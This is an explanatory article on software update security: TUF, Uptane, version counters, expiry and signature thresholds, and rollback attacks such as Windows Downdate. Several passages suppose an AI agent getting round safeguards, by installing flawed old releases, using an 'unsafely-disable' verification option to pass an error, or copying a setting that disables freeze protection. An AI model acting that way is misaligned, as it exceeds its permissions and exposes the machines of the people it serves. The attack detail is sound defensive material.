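According to the *Best practices* for Uptane, a system for updating software in cars, a vehicle's computers reject both metadata with a lower version number than before and software images with a lower release counter than the previous image. The counter matters when an attacker takes over the server that tells vehicles what to install, because the attacker can sign new metadata that has a higher version number but points to an old image. An agent that requests an old release, such as libfoo 1.4, produces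 the same combination of new metadata and old software without any attacker.

Uptane recommends that manufacturers raise the release counter when it is critical to keep older images out. If a new image then turns out to be unreliable, the manufacturer has to use its offline keys to give an older image a higher counter before going back to it.

In Morphir's system, a publisher can withdraw a release by yanking or revoking it. The client stops choosing a yanked release by default but still installs it for anyone who requests that exact version. The client will not install a revoked release, even on an exact request, or launch copies that are already installed. Later metadata may not reinstate a revoked release. Yanking libfoo 1.4 would therefore not stop an agent that requests `libfoo==1.4`. Libfoo's developers might also decline to revoke it because existing projects depend on it, in which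 case a team that wanted it blocked would have to set its own minimum version.

### Why release numbers are hard to order

Developers choose release versions for many reasons, and a higher number doesn't reliably mean newer or safer code.

Many projects maintain parallel branches, so the floor has to give a minimum for each branch. Suppose libfoo also has a 2.x series, release 2.0 contains the same flaw as 1.4, and the developers fix it in 1.5 and 2.1. A single floor of 1.5 would allow the flawed 2.0, because 2.0 is the higher number. Raising the floor to 2.1 would block 2.0 but also the repaired 1.5, which may be the only release an older project can use.

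Distributors often backport security fixes, adding them to an old release instead of moving to a new one. Hewett (2021), in *SBAT component versions*, describes testing shim, a small program that checks the next piece of software when a PC starts. Hewett tried versions 2.04, 2.06 and then 2.02 of GRUB, which loads Linux, and expected shim to refuse the last of them, but 2.02 started normally. A reply explained that shim ignores the software version and compares a separate generation number. The reply gave the example of Debian's GRUB, numbered `2.02+dfsg1-20+deb10u4`, where the ending marks Debian's fourth update to that package for Debian 10. A minimum version of 2.04 would reject that package whatever fixes Debian had added.

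Renumbering can let an old release pass a version floor, the minimum version a device will accept. Memfault's *OTA - Rollback & Downgrades*, a guide from a company that manages device updates, recommends dealing with a faulty release 1.0.1 by issuing 1.0.2, which can be 1.0.0 with a new number. If 1.0.1 contained a security fix, 1.0.2 would lack it and still pass a floor of 1.0.1. Renumbering can also block a new release. If a project switched from date-based numbers to ordinary ones, say from 2025.3 to 1.0, its newest release would fall below any floor set earlier.

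Generation numbers avoid these problems because they record only security fixes. shim's *SBAT.md* explains that each signed program carries a generation number and each machine stores the minimum it will accept. Before this, the industry had to block flawed copies individually. Its response to BootHole, a GRUB flaw made public in 2020, added 150 hashes and three certificates to the block list, which took up about a third of the storage a typical PC has for the list. With generation numbers, raising one minimum blocks every older copy.

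Vendors that maintain their own branch have an additional counter, and no counter may ever go down. In shim's example, a vendor adds a GRUB fix incorrectly and ships the build. It then raises its own counter from 1 to 2, and nobody else has to rebuild anything. *SBAT example*, a slide from Debian's 2026 conference, shows GRUB 2.14 at generation 5, with further counters for Debian's version and for Debian 14.

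The system works because a fairly small group of vendors agrees on when to raise each number. npm and PyPI have no equivalent for ordinary packages, so a team that wants to enforce a minimum version there has to derive it from published security advisories. For libfoo, the minimum would be 1.5 in the 1.x series and 2.1 in the 2.x series, with exceptions for any builds with backported fixes. The team would also have to revise the minimum after each new advisory and decide who may lower it.

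## Expiry dates and signed snapshots

A version counter can't reveal a freeze attack because the version number never falls. To distinguish an attack from a registry that has nothing new to publish, the client needs a signed file that the registry renews on a schedule, even when the packages don't change. Each copy of the file carries an expiry date, and an attacker without the signing key can't produce a new copy when the old one expires.

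When the registry signs each package's release list separately, mix-and-match attacks get past the counter because no check compares one list with another. To prevent these attacks, the registry also has to sign a file that records which versions belong together.

### The Update Framework and its four roles

The Update Framework (TUF) uses both expiry dates and signed snapshots. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on flaws that Cappos and Samuel had found in Linux package managers. TUF's specification also credits Thandy, the updater for the anonymity network Tor. TUF's reference implementation started from Thandy's code. In late 2019 TUF graduated as a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software, according to VMware's *Enhancing Software Update Security With TUF (The Update Framework)* (2020).

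The framework divides signing among four roles, each with its own metadata file:

- **Root** lists the keys that clients should trust for every role.
- **Targets** lists the packages, with their sizes and hashes. It can delegate part of this work to other signers, such as a project's developers.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version number of the targets file and of every delegated release list.
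- **Timestamp** gives the version number and hash of the current snapshot, and expires soon after signing.

The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains why the snapshot and timestamp are separate files, although one file could serve both purposes. Clients download the timestamp very often, so it should be small, whereas the snapshot grows with the number of delegated lists. The timestamp's key also has to be online so that a program can sign at regular intervals, which puts the key at high risk. A publisher can keep the snapshot's key offline if it is separate from the timestamp's.

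Morphir's 2026 specification builds on version 1.0.36 of the framework, while Debian's *types.go*, a source file from a Go client, declares version 1.0.31. Such differences needn't cause problems, because adopters may decide that a matching major version is enough.

One change to the specification's wording matters for security. In *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework*, Sesterhenn, Gommans and colleagues (2022) found version 1.0.30 of the specification unclear about what a client should do after receiving a root file with the same version number as its own. On one reading, the client would skip the check on root's expiry date. On another, an attacker without any keys could keep the client in an endless loop. The current rule removed the ambiguity by accepting only the next root version.

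### One complete update

So far, we have used a single version number for all the metadata in the libfoo repository. In the framework, each file has its own version number, so from here on 40 and 41 are versions of the snapshot.

Suppose the registry's timestamps expire after 1 day, its snapshots after 7 days, and its targets file and release lists after 90 days. The registry signs a new timestamp every day at 09:00 and whenever a package changes. At 11:00 on 10 March, it publishes libfoo 1.5. The table shows only the first four characters of each hash, and expiry times are 09:00 unless stated otherwise.

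| File | Last version before the fix | Version current at noon on 11 March |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Version 200, expires 11 March; snapshot 40, hash `7c1e` | Version 202, expires 12 March; snapshot 41, hash `b83f` |
| Snapshot | Version 40, expires 13 March; app's list 4, libfoo's list 7 | Version 41, expires 17 March at 11:00; app's list 4, libfoo's list 8 |
| libfoo's release list | Version 7, expires 20 May; libfoo 1.4 | Version 8, expires 8 June at 11:00; libfoo 1.4 and 1.5, the latter with hash `4ad0` |

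A machine with libfoo 1.4 installed last checked for updates at noon on 9 March. It has stored root version 3, timestamp 199, snapshot 40 and version 7 of libfoo's list. At noon on 11 March it checks again, and the client follows the specification's order.

1. The client records the time and uses it for every expiry check in this update. Otherwise a file that was valid at the start could expire halfway through.
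2. The client loads root version 3 and requests version 4. The registry has no version 4, so the client keeps version 3 and confirms that it has not expired. It is valid until 31 December.
3. The client downloads the timestamp, up to a fixed maximum size, and checks the signature. Version 202 is higher than 199, and snapshot 41 is higher than 40. The timestamp expires tomorrow, so the client saves it.
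4. The client downloads snapshot 41 and checks that its hash is `b83f`, as the timestamp requires. It then checks the signature and the version number, and confirms that no release list has disappeared or gone down in version. The snapshot is valid until 17 March, so the client saves it.
5. The client checks the targets file, which is unchanged and valid until 31 May, and follows its delegation to libfoo's release list. The list must carry a valid signature, an expiry date in the future and exactly the version number that the snapshot gives, which is 8.
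6. The package manager chooses libfoo 1.5. The client downloads no more bytes than the release list allows, checks that the hash is `4ad0`, and only then passes the file to the package manager.

An attacker who controls the mirror but has no keys could try each of the three attacks against this update.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Where the update stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Timestamp 198 | Step 3, because 198 is lower than 199 |
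| Freeze | Timestamp 200 | Step 3, because it expired at 09:00 |
| Mix-and-match | Snapshot 41 with version 7 of libfoo's list | Step 5, because the snapshot requires version 8 |

Replacing the snapshot as well doesn't help the attacker. Snapshot 40 would match version 7 of libfoo's list, but its hash doesn't match the one in timestamp 202, so the client rejects it at step 4.

The sequence has a gap if the attacker sends timestamp 199 again. The client already has that version, so under the specification it stops without an error before it reaches the expiry check, just as it would on a day with no updates. A client that then reported "up to date" after step 3 and did nothing more could stay frozen indefinitely. A separate rule protects against this by forbidding clients to trust an expired file. Amazon's client, whose code appears in Docs.rs' *tough 0.22.0*, enforces the rule by checking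 the earliest expiry date again whenever a program requests a package.

An attacker can also interfere before any of these checks. Sesterhenn and colleagues found that the Python client read a metadata file's contents before verifying its signature, so an attacker without keys could insert an enormous number. At the default size limit of 5 million bytes, reading it would take about two minutes. They worried that users would give up and stay on an old release. A harness that stops slow commands could also keep an agent on an old release.

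### Publishing while clients are downloading

Registries change while clients are reading them. If PyPI replaced its snapshot between a client's steps 3 and 4, the hash would no longer match and the client would report an attack. Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues (2013) expect the metadata to change as often as every minute in *PEP 458*, their proposal for adding the framework to PyPI, so these false alarms would happen often.

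A registry can prevent clients from mixing files from different states by keeping each published state as a consistent snapshot, a complete set of files that it never overwrites. It puts the version number in each metadata file's name, such as `41.snapshot.json`, and the hash in each package file's name. A client that started with snapshot 40 can then finish downloading that state's files while the registry publishes snapshot 41. Only the timestamp file keeps a fixed name, because a client can't know its latest version number in advance.

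When a developer uploads libfoo 1.5, the registry first writes the new release list, then a snapshot that refers to it, and finally a timestamp that refers to the snapshot. This order keeps clients from looking for the new files until all of them are in place. Under the proposal, PyPI could accept many uploads at once but would publish the resulting snapshots one after another.

### How long a freeze can last

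An attacker can replay a file until it expires and can postpone the expiry date only by signing a new copy, so a freeze ends at the earliest expiry date among the files the attacker cannot re-sign. The table shows when this happens for a client that has a correct clock and hasn't yet received the metadata for libfoo 1.5.

| Keys the attacker holds | File that ends the freeze | Longest freeze after a fix | In the libfoo example |
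|---|---|---|---|
| None | Timestamp | 1 day | 22 hours, until 11 March |
| Timestamp | Snapshot | 7 days | 70 hours, until 13 March |
| Timestamp and snapshot | libfoo's release list | 90 days | About 71 days, until 20 May |

Without a key, the attacker can only replay timestamp 200. The freeze lasts longest when the registry signed the last timestamp moments before it published the fix.

An attacker with the timestamp key can sign a new timestamp every day that has a higher number and a new date but still contains the hash of snapshot 40. The client sees a normal sequence of timestamps until snapshot 40 expires.

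An attacker who also has the snapshot key can sign new snapshots that keep libfoo's list at version 7, and can create mixtures from release lists that are new to the client. The attacker still can't change the release lists, so version 7 of libfoo's list expires on 20 May. If administrators discover the theft and publish a new root file that replaces the stolen keys, the attacker can withhold it, but that doesn't change the expiry date.

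A typical freeze is shorter than the maximum. Suppose a file is valid for time *L*, the registry renews it every *r*, and fixes appear at random times. When a fix comes out, the latest old copy has between *L* − *r* and *L* left before it expires, or *L* − *r*/2 on average. A one-day timestamp renewed daily allows an average freeze of 12 hours. Renewing it every 12 hours leaves time to repair a failed signing job, but raises the average freeze to 18 hours because the latest old copy has more time left when a fix comes out.

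Morphir limits timestamps to 24 hours, snapshots to 7 days and targets to 30 days, which would cut the last row of the table from 90 days to 30. The PyPI proposal recommends one day for timestamps, snapshots and the files that list packages, and one year for root and the top-level targets file. But it lets a single online key sign all the one-day files, on the grounds that an attacker who broke into PyPI could probably take every key stored there. An attacker with that key could keep renewing those files, but could also list malicious packages and so wouldn't need a freeze.

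### What happens when metadata expires

When the client finds that the metadata has expired, it reports a possible freeze attack and stops the update. It still doesn't have libfoo 1.5, and libfoo 1.4 keeps running with its flaw. The client now knows that it may be missing updates, but it still has to get them from somewhere. An attacker who controls the connection can always block downloads, so the framework guarantees only that the client will notice.

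An error about expired metadata is useful because a freeze works best when nobody knows about it. A machine's owner who sees the error can try another mirror or investigate. The framework supplies only the details of the error and leaves the response to the software that uses it. On an unattended server, the error may go into a log that nobody reads. When an agent runs the update, the error goes to the model, which may or may not mention it in its final message.

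In Morphir, a client with expired metadata can't choose a new version of a program, but an installed program still works unless the client has already learned that the publisher revoked it. If expired metadata disabled installed programs, anyone who could block a machine's downloads for a day could shut them down.

Even with current metadata, a machine need not install the newest release, and some teams deliberately wait.

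### Wrong clocks, missed signatures and offline machines

An expiry check depends on an accurate clock. If a machine's clock is ten days slow, the client accepts a one-day timestamp for eleven days, and every limit in the freeze table grows by the same ten days. If the clock is fast, the client rejects metadata that is still valid. Kuppusamy and colleagues chose one day for PyPI's timestamps partly to allow for badly set clocks. Whether to offer a special mode for users whose clocks are wrong is still an open question in the framework's specification.

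Tryzelaar and Lock (2020) point out in *TUF Metadata Initialization and Backstop* that a local attacker could set a machine's clock back to install from expired metadata. They propose storing minimum metadata versions in a signed, read-only part of the disk, so that a client would refuse old metadata whatever the clock showed. TUF's maintainers have deferred the proposal. Uptane (2022) removed the dedicated time server it used to describe for cars and let manufacturers choose any reliable source of time.

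Expiry also requires publishers to keep renewing their metadata. If the job that signs timestamps fails on a Friday evening, clients will be refusing to update by Sunday, even though nothing is wrong with the packages. Programs can renew timestamps, but people have to renew the root metadata with offline keys, perhaps once a year, which is easy to forget. A client can't tell from the expiry date alone whether the cause is an attack, a missed renewal or its own faulty clock.

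A one-day timestamp is nearly useless for a machine without a network connection. Tryzelaar and Lock give the example of a device that receives updates on a USB stick, which may be installed days or weeks after the files are copied. Such devices need long expiry periods, which also give an attacker longer to replay old files. With the proposed minimum versions, a publisher could allow long periods and still block old metadata by raising the minimum. Morphir's offline mode is stricter. It will start programs that are already installed, but will install a new release only from stored metadata that hasn't expired.

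Other tools let the user ignore the dates. The tough library has a setting called `Unsafe`, intended for certain offline uses, which gives up the framework's security guarantees, according to the documentation on Docs.rs. The PyPI proposal recommends that pip have an option called `--unsafely-disable-package-verification` to work around unforeseen failures. The name is deliberately long to help users understand the danger. That may make a person hesitate, but an agent trying to get past an error can type a long option as easily as a short one.

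### Debian's Valid-Until field

Debian has an older and simpler form of expiry. In September 2008 it began adding a `Valid-Until` date to Release, its signed top-level file. The date was initially seven days ahead for the main archive. Release serves as both snapshot and timestamp, and an attacker without a key could freeze a client for up to seven days. A participant in the original discussion noticed that an attacker could also replay Release files from before the change, which had no expiry date, unless APT refused files without one.

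Nearly nine years later, Jakub Wilk reported that the protection did not work, because an attacker could answer requests for Debian's security archive with files from its main archive. Those files carried valid signatures but lacked the security updates, so the attacker didn't need to replay an old copy of the security archive. Kalnischkies (2017), in *Bug#863317*, replied that users could fix this by setting APT to accept only one particular key for the security archive. Newer versions of APT also required the date of each Release file to move forward, which made the substitution harder on a machine that had recently received security updates. Kalnischkies added that encrypting the connection would not have helped, because the attacker might be running the mirror.

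Debian's *Bug#863317* (2017) records a further objection, that the key pin apparently lasted only while the stored Release file was valid. If so, an attacker could serve the genuine security file until it expired and then switch to the main archive. The framework avoids this kind of substitution because every repository has its own root file and keys, so a client would reject another repository's files at the signature check.

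The effect of the expiry field depends on the client. In a 2025 Debian mailing list discussion, one participant said that APT would warn about an outdated repository. Lefevre (2025), in *apt config options to specify the CA of the https repository*, pointed out that Debian's description of the format does not specify how clients handle expired files. A reply in the same thread advised checking the client and noted that APT has several settings for this.

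People have good reasons to change those settings. Debian keeps dated copies of its archive for rebuilding old systems, but most of their Release files expired long ago, so users turn off APT's `check-valid-until` option. *apt ignoring check-valid-until flag* (Glaubitz, 2020) reports that this wasn't enough for one 2019 archive, because APT then ignores the Release file's expiry date but still checks the signing key's. An agent that copies the setting from such a build into an ordinary machine's configuration would remove that machine's protection against freeze attacks.

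## Separate keys and signature thresholds

Version counters and expiry dates stop an attacker who can only replay old files, but one who steals a signing key can sign new files with higher version numbers and later expiry dates. The damage depends on what clients trust that key to sign and whether one signature is enough.

In August 2008, an intruder broke into the server that signed Fedora's packages. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed it in on that same server. If the intruder had captured the passphrase, they could have taken over any Fedora machine that installed or updated software. Fedora then sent users a replacement key in a package signed with the old one, but anyone who had stolen the old key could have done the same.

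Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) use this case and others in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* to argue that designers should expect keys to be compromised. Among the systems they examined, all those that signed files relied on a single key's signature. They designed The Update Framework so that each key has a limited role and the most important roles require signatures from several keys.

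### What a thief gains from each key

Suppose the thief can also answer the client's requests, for example by running a mirror.

With the timestamp key, a thief can prolong a freeze but can't change what any package contains.

An attacker who steals only the snapshot key gains nothing, since clients accept only the snapshot whose hash appears in the timestamp. If the attacker also has the timestamp key, they can freeze clients for longer than with the timestamp key alone and can mount mix-and-match attacks.

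A thief needs the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys to install malware. The targets key signs the list of packages, but the client will reject a forged list unless the snapshot gives its version number and the timestamp confirms the snapshot.

Libfoo's developers sign their release list with a delegated key, which the targets file authorises for libfoo alone. Someone who steals that key can't sign anything for app, and the registry can cancel the key by signing a new targets file without it. In a trial with PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own delegated role.

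The root keys authorise all the others. A thief with enough of them can appoint their own keys to every role and install anything.

| Keys stolen | Longer freeze | Mix-and-match | Malicious software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Yes | No | No |
| Snapshot, targets or both | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and targets | Yes | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
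| Enough root keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Automation weakens some of this protection. If a registry automatically signs a new snapshot whenever a developer uploads something, a thief who has libfoo's key and can upload files doesn't need the snapshot or timestamp keys, because the registry will sign with them after the thief's upload.

The targets role also remains trusted for libfoo after delegating it, so either key can sign for the package on its own. A publisher who wants both signatures has to require them explicitly. Uptane's standard for cars allows this with a "multi-role delegation", in which several roles must sign the same metadata.

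### How thresholds work

A threshold of *k* of *n* means that clients trust a file only if at least *k* of *n* authorised keys have signed it. If thieves steal each key with probability *p*, and each theft is independent of the others, the chance that they get enough keys is

P = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* keys from *n*.

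If the threshold is 3 of 5 and each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, the chance that thieves steal exactly three keys is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the chances for four and five keys brings the total to about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key.

Owners can also lose keys. A role that requires signatures from 3 of 5 keys becomes unusable when three are lost, because only two remain. If each key independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance of this happening is 0.86%.

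| Threshold | Thieves can sign (5% theft per key) | Owners can't sign (10% loss per key) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

The 5% and 10% figures are illustrative, and Samuel and colleagues note that nobody can estimate such probabilities well. The comparison still shows that requiring every key raises the risk of lockout. They suggest that even a small project can use 2 of 2, which makes theft much less likely but nearly doubles the chance that the owners lock themselves out.

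That is tolerable for the targets role, because the root keyholders can appoint new targets keys. The PyPI proposal by Kuppusamy and colleagues relies on this when it recommends a threshold of 2 of 2 for the top-level targets file, which rarely changes. Under the proposal, administrators destroy both keys as soon as they have signed the file. Spare keys matter more for the root role, because no higher role can appoint replacements.

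Shyft's *Operational Signing Keys* describes a loss of this kind in 2026. The software project had one recoverable copy of its main signing key, on an encrypted backup device, and found during a review that it could no longer read that copy. Nobody appeared to have stolen anything. Separate keys for day-to-day signing still worked, so the project kept publishing releases while it created a new main key.

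### What makes keys fail together

The formula assumes that losing one key makes losing another no more likely. That assumption is false if five keys are on one laptop, because whoever takes the laptop gets them all. Keys made with the same faulty software can all be guessable, so Samuel and colleagues recommend using different algorithms and programs to create them. Having several keyholders also adds much less protection if they sign whatever a colleague sends them, and approvals by several AI models could have the same weakness.

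Even a small risk shared by all the keys can outweigh the risk of separate thefts. If there is a 1% chance that a single event exposes all five keys, the chance of a successful theft under 3 of 5 rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding more keys would hardly reduce that chance, so the owners would have to remove the shared cause.

Sigstore is a widely used service for signing software. Its *A New Kind of Trust Root* explains that Sigstore chose five keyholders for its root from different companies and regions, and that they created their keys on hardware devices during a live stream. By default, three of the five must sign the root and targets files, according to Sigstore's root-signing instructions.

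The Update Framework requires clients to count no more than one signature per key towards a threshold. Otherwise, an attacker with one stolen key could sign a file three times and meet a threshold of three.

### Changing the root keys

In the specification's example, root version 1 has a threshold of 2 and version 2 has a threshold of 3. The new file needs signatures from at least two keys listed in version 1 and at least three keys listed in version 2.

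Suppose version 1 lists keys A, B and C, and the administrators learn that someone has stolen C. They write version 2, which lists A, B, D, E and F.

1. A and B sign version 2, which satisfies the old threshold of 2.
2. D signs as well. A, B and D all appear in version 2, so the new threshold of 3 is also satisfied.
3. A client with version 1 checks both conditions, saves version 2 and stops trusting C.

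Three signatures are enough here because A and B count towards both thresholds. If the administrators had replaced every key, they would have needed five. Signatures from the old keys show that the previous keyholders approved the change, while those from the new keys show that enough of the new keyholders can use their keys. This second check prevents the administrators from publishing a root file that nobody could later replace.

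The thief with key C can't sign a competing version 2, because one signature is below the old threshold. A thief with both B and C could sign one that lists only the thief's own keys. The framework has no safe way to recover from that. Its specification advises assuming that the attackers have installed malware on affected machines, and the publisher has to deliver new root keys by some other route.

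Retired keys also remain dangerous as long as some clients still trust them. A container image built last year may still hold root version 1, and the client inside it will trust any version 2 that two of the old keys have signed. Version 1's expiry date doesn't help, because the client ignores it while looking for a newer root. The administrators therefore have to destroy the old keys or keep guarding them, even after most clients have updated to a newer root.

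### Uptane's director and image repository

To decide what each vehicle installs, a car manufacturer needs a server that can sign instructions at any moment. That server's key has to be online, where it is easier to steal. *Uptane*, by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, deals with this by separating the job of choosing software from the job of approving it.

The image repository holds the software images, and the manufacturer or its suppliers sign the list of approved images with offline keys. The director is an online server that looks up which computers a vehicle contains and signs a list of which image each one should install. The director lets the manufacturer stop distributing a faulty image at once, without fetching its offline keys.

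The vehicle's main computer checks that the file name, length, hashes and release counter in the director's instructions match those in the image repository's metadata. Uptane uses the release counter to block older images. It also forbids the director from delegating, so an intruder who controls the director can't use it to appoint other signers.

An attacker who takes over the director can still tell a car to install software versions that don't work together, which might stop the car from functioning. They can also leave a repaired image out of the instructions. If the director lists nothing new, the vehicle normally ends its check without consulting the image repository, so it doesn't discover the omission.

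The attacker can't install malware on a computer that makes both checks, because no offline key has signed the malware. They can't install an image with a lower release counter either. But if the manufacturer gave the flawed image and the repaired one the same counter, the attacker can reinstall the flawed one.

Some small computers in a car can't store or check that much metadata, so they verify only the director's list. They rely on the main computer to compare it with the image repository. If an attacker controls both the director and the main computer, the small computers will accept any software. Uptane's standard assumes that an attacker may take over either the director or the image repository, but not both.

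An agent that selects packages is much like the director. It works online and decides what a machine installs, and a hostile web page or file can mislead it. If the installer accepted only packages from a list signed with keys the agent couldn't use, a misled agent could choose a bad combination or skip an update, but it couldn't install a package that wasn't on the list. It could still choose libfoo 1.4 if the list included it and no release counter or version floor ruled it out.

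Public registries don't provide such a list, because anyone can upload to them. Companies can create one by running a private mirror that holds only approved packages. In the discussion of the PyPI proposal by Kuppusamy and colleagues, a member of Python's security response team described this as the workaround most of his peers were adopting. The separation disappears if the agent can also add packages to the mirror or point the installer at a different registry.

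### Adoption by 2026

PyPI still doesn't appear to use The Update Framework for its packages, 13 years after the first proposal. Python's developers postponed the proposal in early 2019 because nobody had the money to build it. A $100,000 gift from Facebook for PyPI security helped revive it, according to the discussion of the plan by Kuppusamy and colleagues. EuroPython's *It's happening* (2024) announced a separate service that would make the work easier, but said the proposal was not yet in production. Python's *Packaging PEPs*, the official index, still lists it among proposals that are accepted but may not be implemented yet.

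The plan would also provide only part of the framework's protection. PyPI would sign the lists of packages with an online key so that uploads are available immediately, but the framework's specification forbids online keys for roles that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. A companion proposal would let developers sign their own releases with keys kept off PyPI, but according to Python's page for it, discussion had to wait until the first proposal was approved.

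Sigstore has spread much faster. It issues short-lived certificates tied to a publisher's online identity, so developers have no long-term key to guard. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) lists npm, PyPI and Kubernetes among its users. PyPI accepts Sigstore attestations, which are signed statements about where a file came from. According to Sigstore, projects produce them by default if they use the standard GitHub publishing tool with Trusted Publishing, which lets a build service upload releases without a stored password or token.

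PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing by the end of 2025, and that over 20% of that year's uploads came through it. The number of uploads with attestations may be lower, because not every project uses the GitHub tool.

Sigstore uses The Update Framework to distribute its trusted keys and certificates, which means many developers depend on the framework without knowing it. This use protects Sigstore's keys but not PyPI's lists of packages, so it doesn't help a client detect that it is missing a newer release.

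Docker is abandoning the framework. Its Docker Content Trust service used the framework to protect container images, but users had to switch the service on, and fewer than 0.05% of downloads from Docker's public registry relied on it. Docker plans to shut the service down completely on 8 December 2026. Docker says the underlying code no longer has maintainers and that newer tools store signatures next to the image, without needing a separate system. Microsoft Azure will remove support for Docker Content Trust from its own registry in March 2028.

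Docker recommends using the newer tools to prove who published an image, and requesting an image by its hash to get exactly the same contents each time. Neither method shows whether a client's image is outdated, so teams that switch to them need another way to detect freezes and rollbacks.

An organisation may install the framework and still not use thresholds. The signing page of Thomson Reuters (2026), a large information company, shows a repository where one person's signature is enough for both the root and targets files. If someone stole that person's key, the separation between those two roles would offer little protection.

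Cost and inconvenience explain much of the slow uptake, but experience with earlier signatures also discouraged people. PyPI used to accept signatures made with GPG, an older signing program. *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* reports that almost nobody used them, and that nearly two-thirds of the signatures uploaded in the final year came from keys that nobody could meaningfully validate. One person replied that PyPI's administrators were partly to blame for the low use, because they had been hinting for years that they would drop the feature.

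The security team member who recommended private mirrors had a more basic objection. He knew of no case in which anyone had corrupted PyPI's stored data in a way the framework would detect, but people uploaded malicious packages every day that its metadata would mark as legitimate. That is a good reason to work on malicious uploads first, but a weaker reason to do without the framework, because a single break-in at PyPI could affect everyone who installs from it.

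### Malicious releases with valid signatures

Around the time of the Fedora break-in, an intruder at Red Hat got several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, signed with the company's key. Red Hat believed the key was safe because extracting it from its special hardware required physical access. But Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to stealing the key, since a client can't tell the difference. Red Hat had no secure way to make clients stop trusting the malicious packages.

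Attackers can now get the same result by hijacking a developer's account. PyPI (2025) describes Shai-Hulud, a campaign that used compromised npm accounts to publish malicious packages, which then stole more credentials and spread further. A registry that signs every upload automatically will sign these packages too. A maintainer who turns malicious can publish such packages without hijacking an account.

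A threshold can help if libfoo's developers apply it to their own release list. If the list needs signatures from two of three maintainers, a thief who takes over one maintainer's account and key can't publish alone. But if malware gets into the package before the maintainers sign it, they may all sign it in good faith. Samuel and colleagues leave attacks on the development process out of scope, as does the Uptane standard.

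Registries can still limit what a hijacked account can do. In early 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM and Telnyx, two popular Python packages, through a build tool that the projects referred to by a changeable name rather than a fixed version. The incident revived an older proposal, and PyPI no longer accepts new files for releases more than 14 days old, LinuxBot reports in *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days*. An attacker who hijacks libfoo's account therefore cannot add a poisoned file to an old release such as libfoo 1.4, which many projects may have pinned. The attacker can still publish a malicious libfoo 1.6, which would reach anyone who installs new releases without waiting.

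## Rollback by someone who already has administrator rights

The defences described so far protect an honest client from a hostile network or from a thief with stolen keys. They do little against someone who controls the machine. An administrator can delete the stored version number, replace the program that checks it, or install the old release by hand. An agent with permission to install software can do much the same, even when nobody has misled it.

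Attackers and researchers have explored rollback by an administrator most thoroughly on Windows. The remedies come from PC firmware and Android phones, whose designers wanted a minimum version that even an administrator couldn't lower.

### BlackLotus

When a PC starts, its firmware (the software built into the machine) loads a small program called a boot loader, which starts the operating system. If Secure Boot is on, the firmware first checks the boot loader's signature. It keeps one list of certificates it trusts and another, called the DBX, of files and certificates it must refuse.

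In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows boot loader that let attackers remove Secure Boot's rules. It didn't add the flawed copies to the DBX, so firmware still accepted their signatures. WeLiveSecurity's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) describes a bootkit that exploited this. BlackLotus sold on hacking forums for $5,000. It runs before the operating system and can disable its protections. An attacker with administrator rights could install it on a fully patched Windows 11 machine because it brought its own copies of the old boot files. Some versions of the installer downloaded them from a public Microsoft server.

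BlackLotus had to roll the machine back to the flawed boot loader only once. While that boot loader ran, the malware added its own key to a list of trusted keys that programs can't change once the operating system is running. From then on, the machine accepted the malware's signature.

### Windows Downdate

Alon Leviev, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, wondered whether the rest of Windows was protected against the same trick. SafeBreach's *Windows Downdate* (2024) presents his tool for making Windows Update install old files.

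Windows Update has two parts. A client, which administrators can use, submits an update. A more privileged service checks the update's signatures and writes a list of changes for Windows to make at the next restart. The service kept administrators from editing that list, but they could change the setting that specified which list Windows used. At restart, Windows applied the list without checking it again, because the service normally writes one only after verifying the update. An administrator could therefore substitute a list that replaced current system files with old ones.

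Windows then reported that it was fully updated, because it based that message on the update that had apparently just finished, not on which versions were on the disk. Leviev also altered the program that carries out the lists so that later updates seemed to install but changed nothing, and he altered a repair tool so that it no longer detected damage.

The tool undid protections that Microsoft had designed to withstand administrators. Virtualization-based security (VBS) keeps login secrets and some security checks in an area of memory that even the kernel, the core of the operating system, cannot read. Leviev gained access to that area by rolling back two components inside it to versions with known flaws. He also rolled back the hypervisor, the program that keeps the area separate, to a version from two years earlier, but he assumed that this version had an exploitable flaw and didn't demonstrate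 one. SafeBreach extrapolated from a few demonstrations when it said that the tool exposes a machine to "thousands of past vulnerabilities", but Leviev found nothing in these components that would have stopped other downgrades.

An administrator can lock VBS on by storing its settings in the firmware, where changes made in Windows don't affect them. Leviev bypassed this lock by replacing one of the VBS files with an invalid one, after which Windows started normally without VBS. According to SafeBreach's *An Update on Windows Downdate* (2024), another setting, "Mandatory", prevents the machine from starting in that situation, and Leviev found no way around it. But someone has to turn it on by hand, and Microsoft documented it only in September 2024.

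### Microsoft's response

SafeBreach told Microsoft about the problem in February 2024. When Leviev presented his work that August, Microsoft acknowledged two flaws but had no patch ready for the one in VBS. Microsoft said that blocking "such a large quantity of files" needed rigorous testing, SecurityWeek reported. It offered an optional policy in the meantime. According to the security company ReversingLabs, Microsoft fixed the second flaw, in Windows Update, that October.

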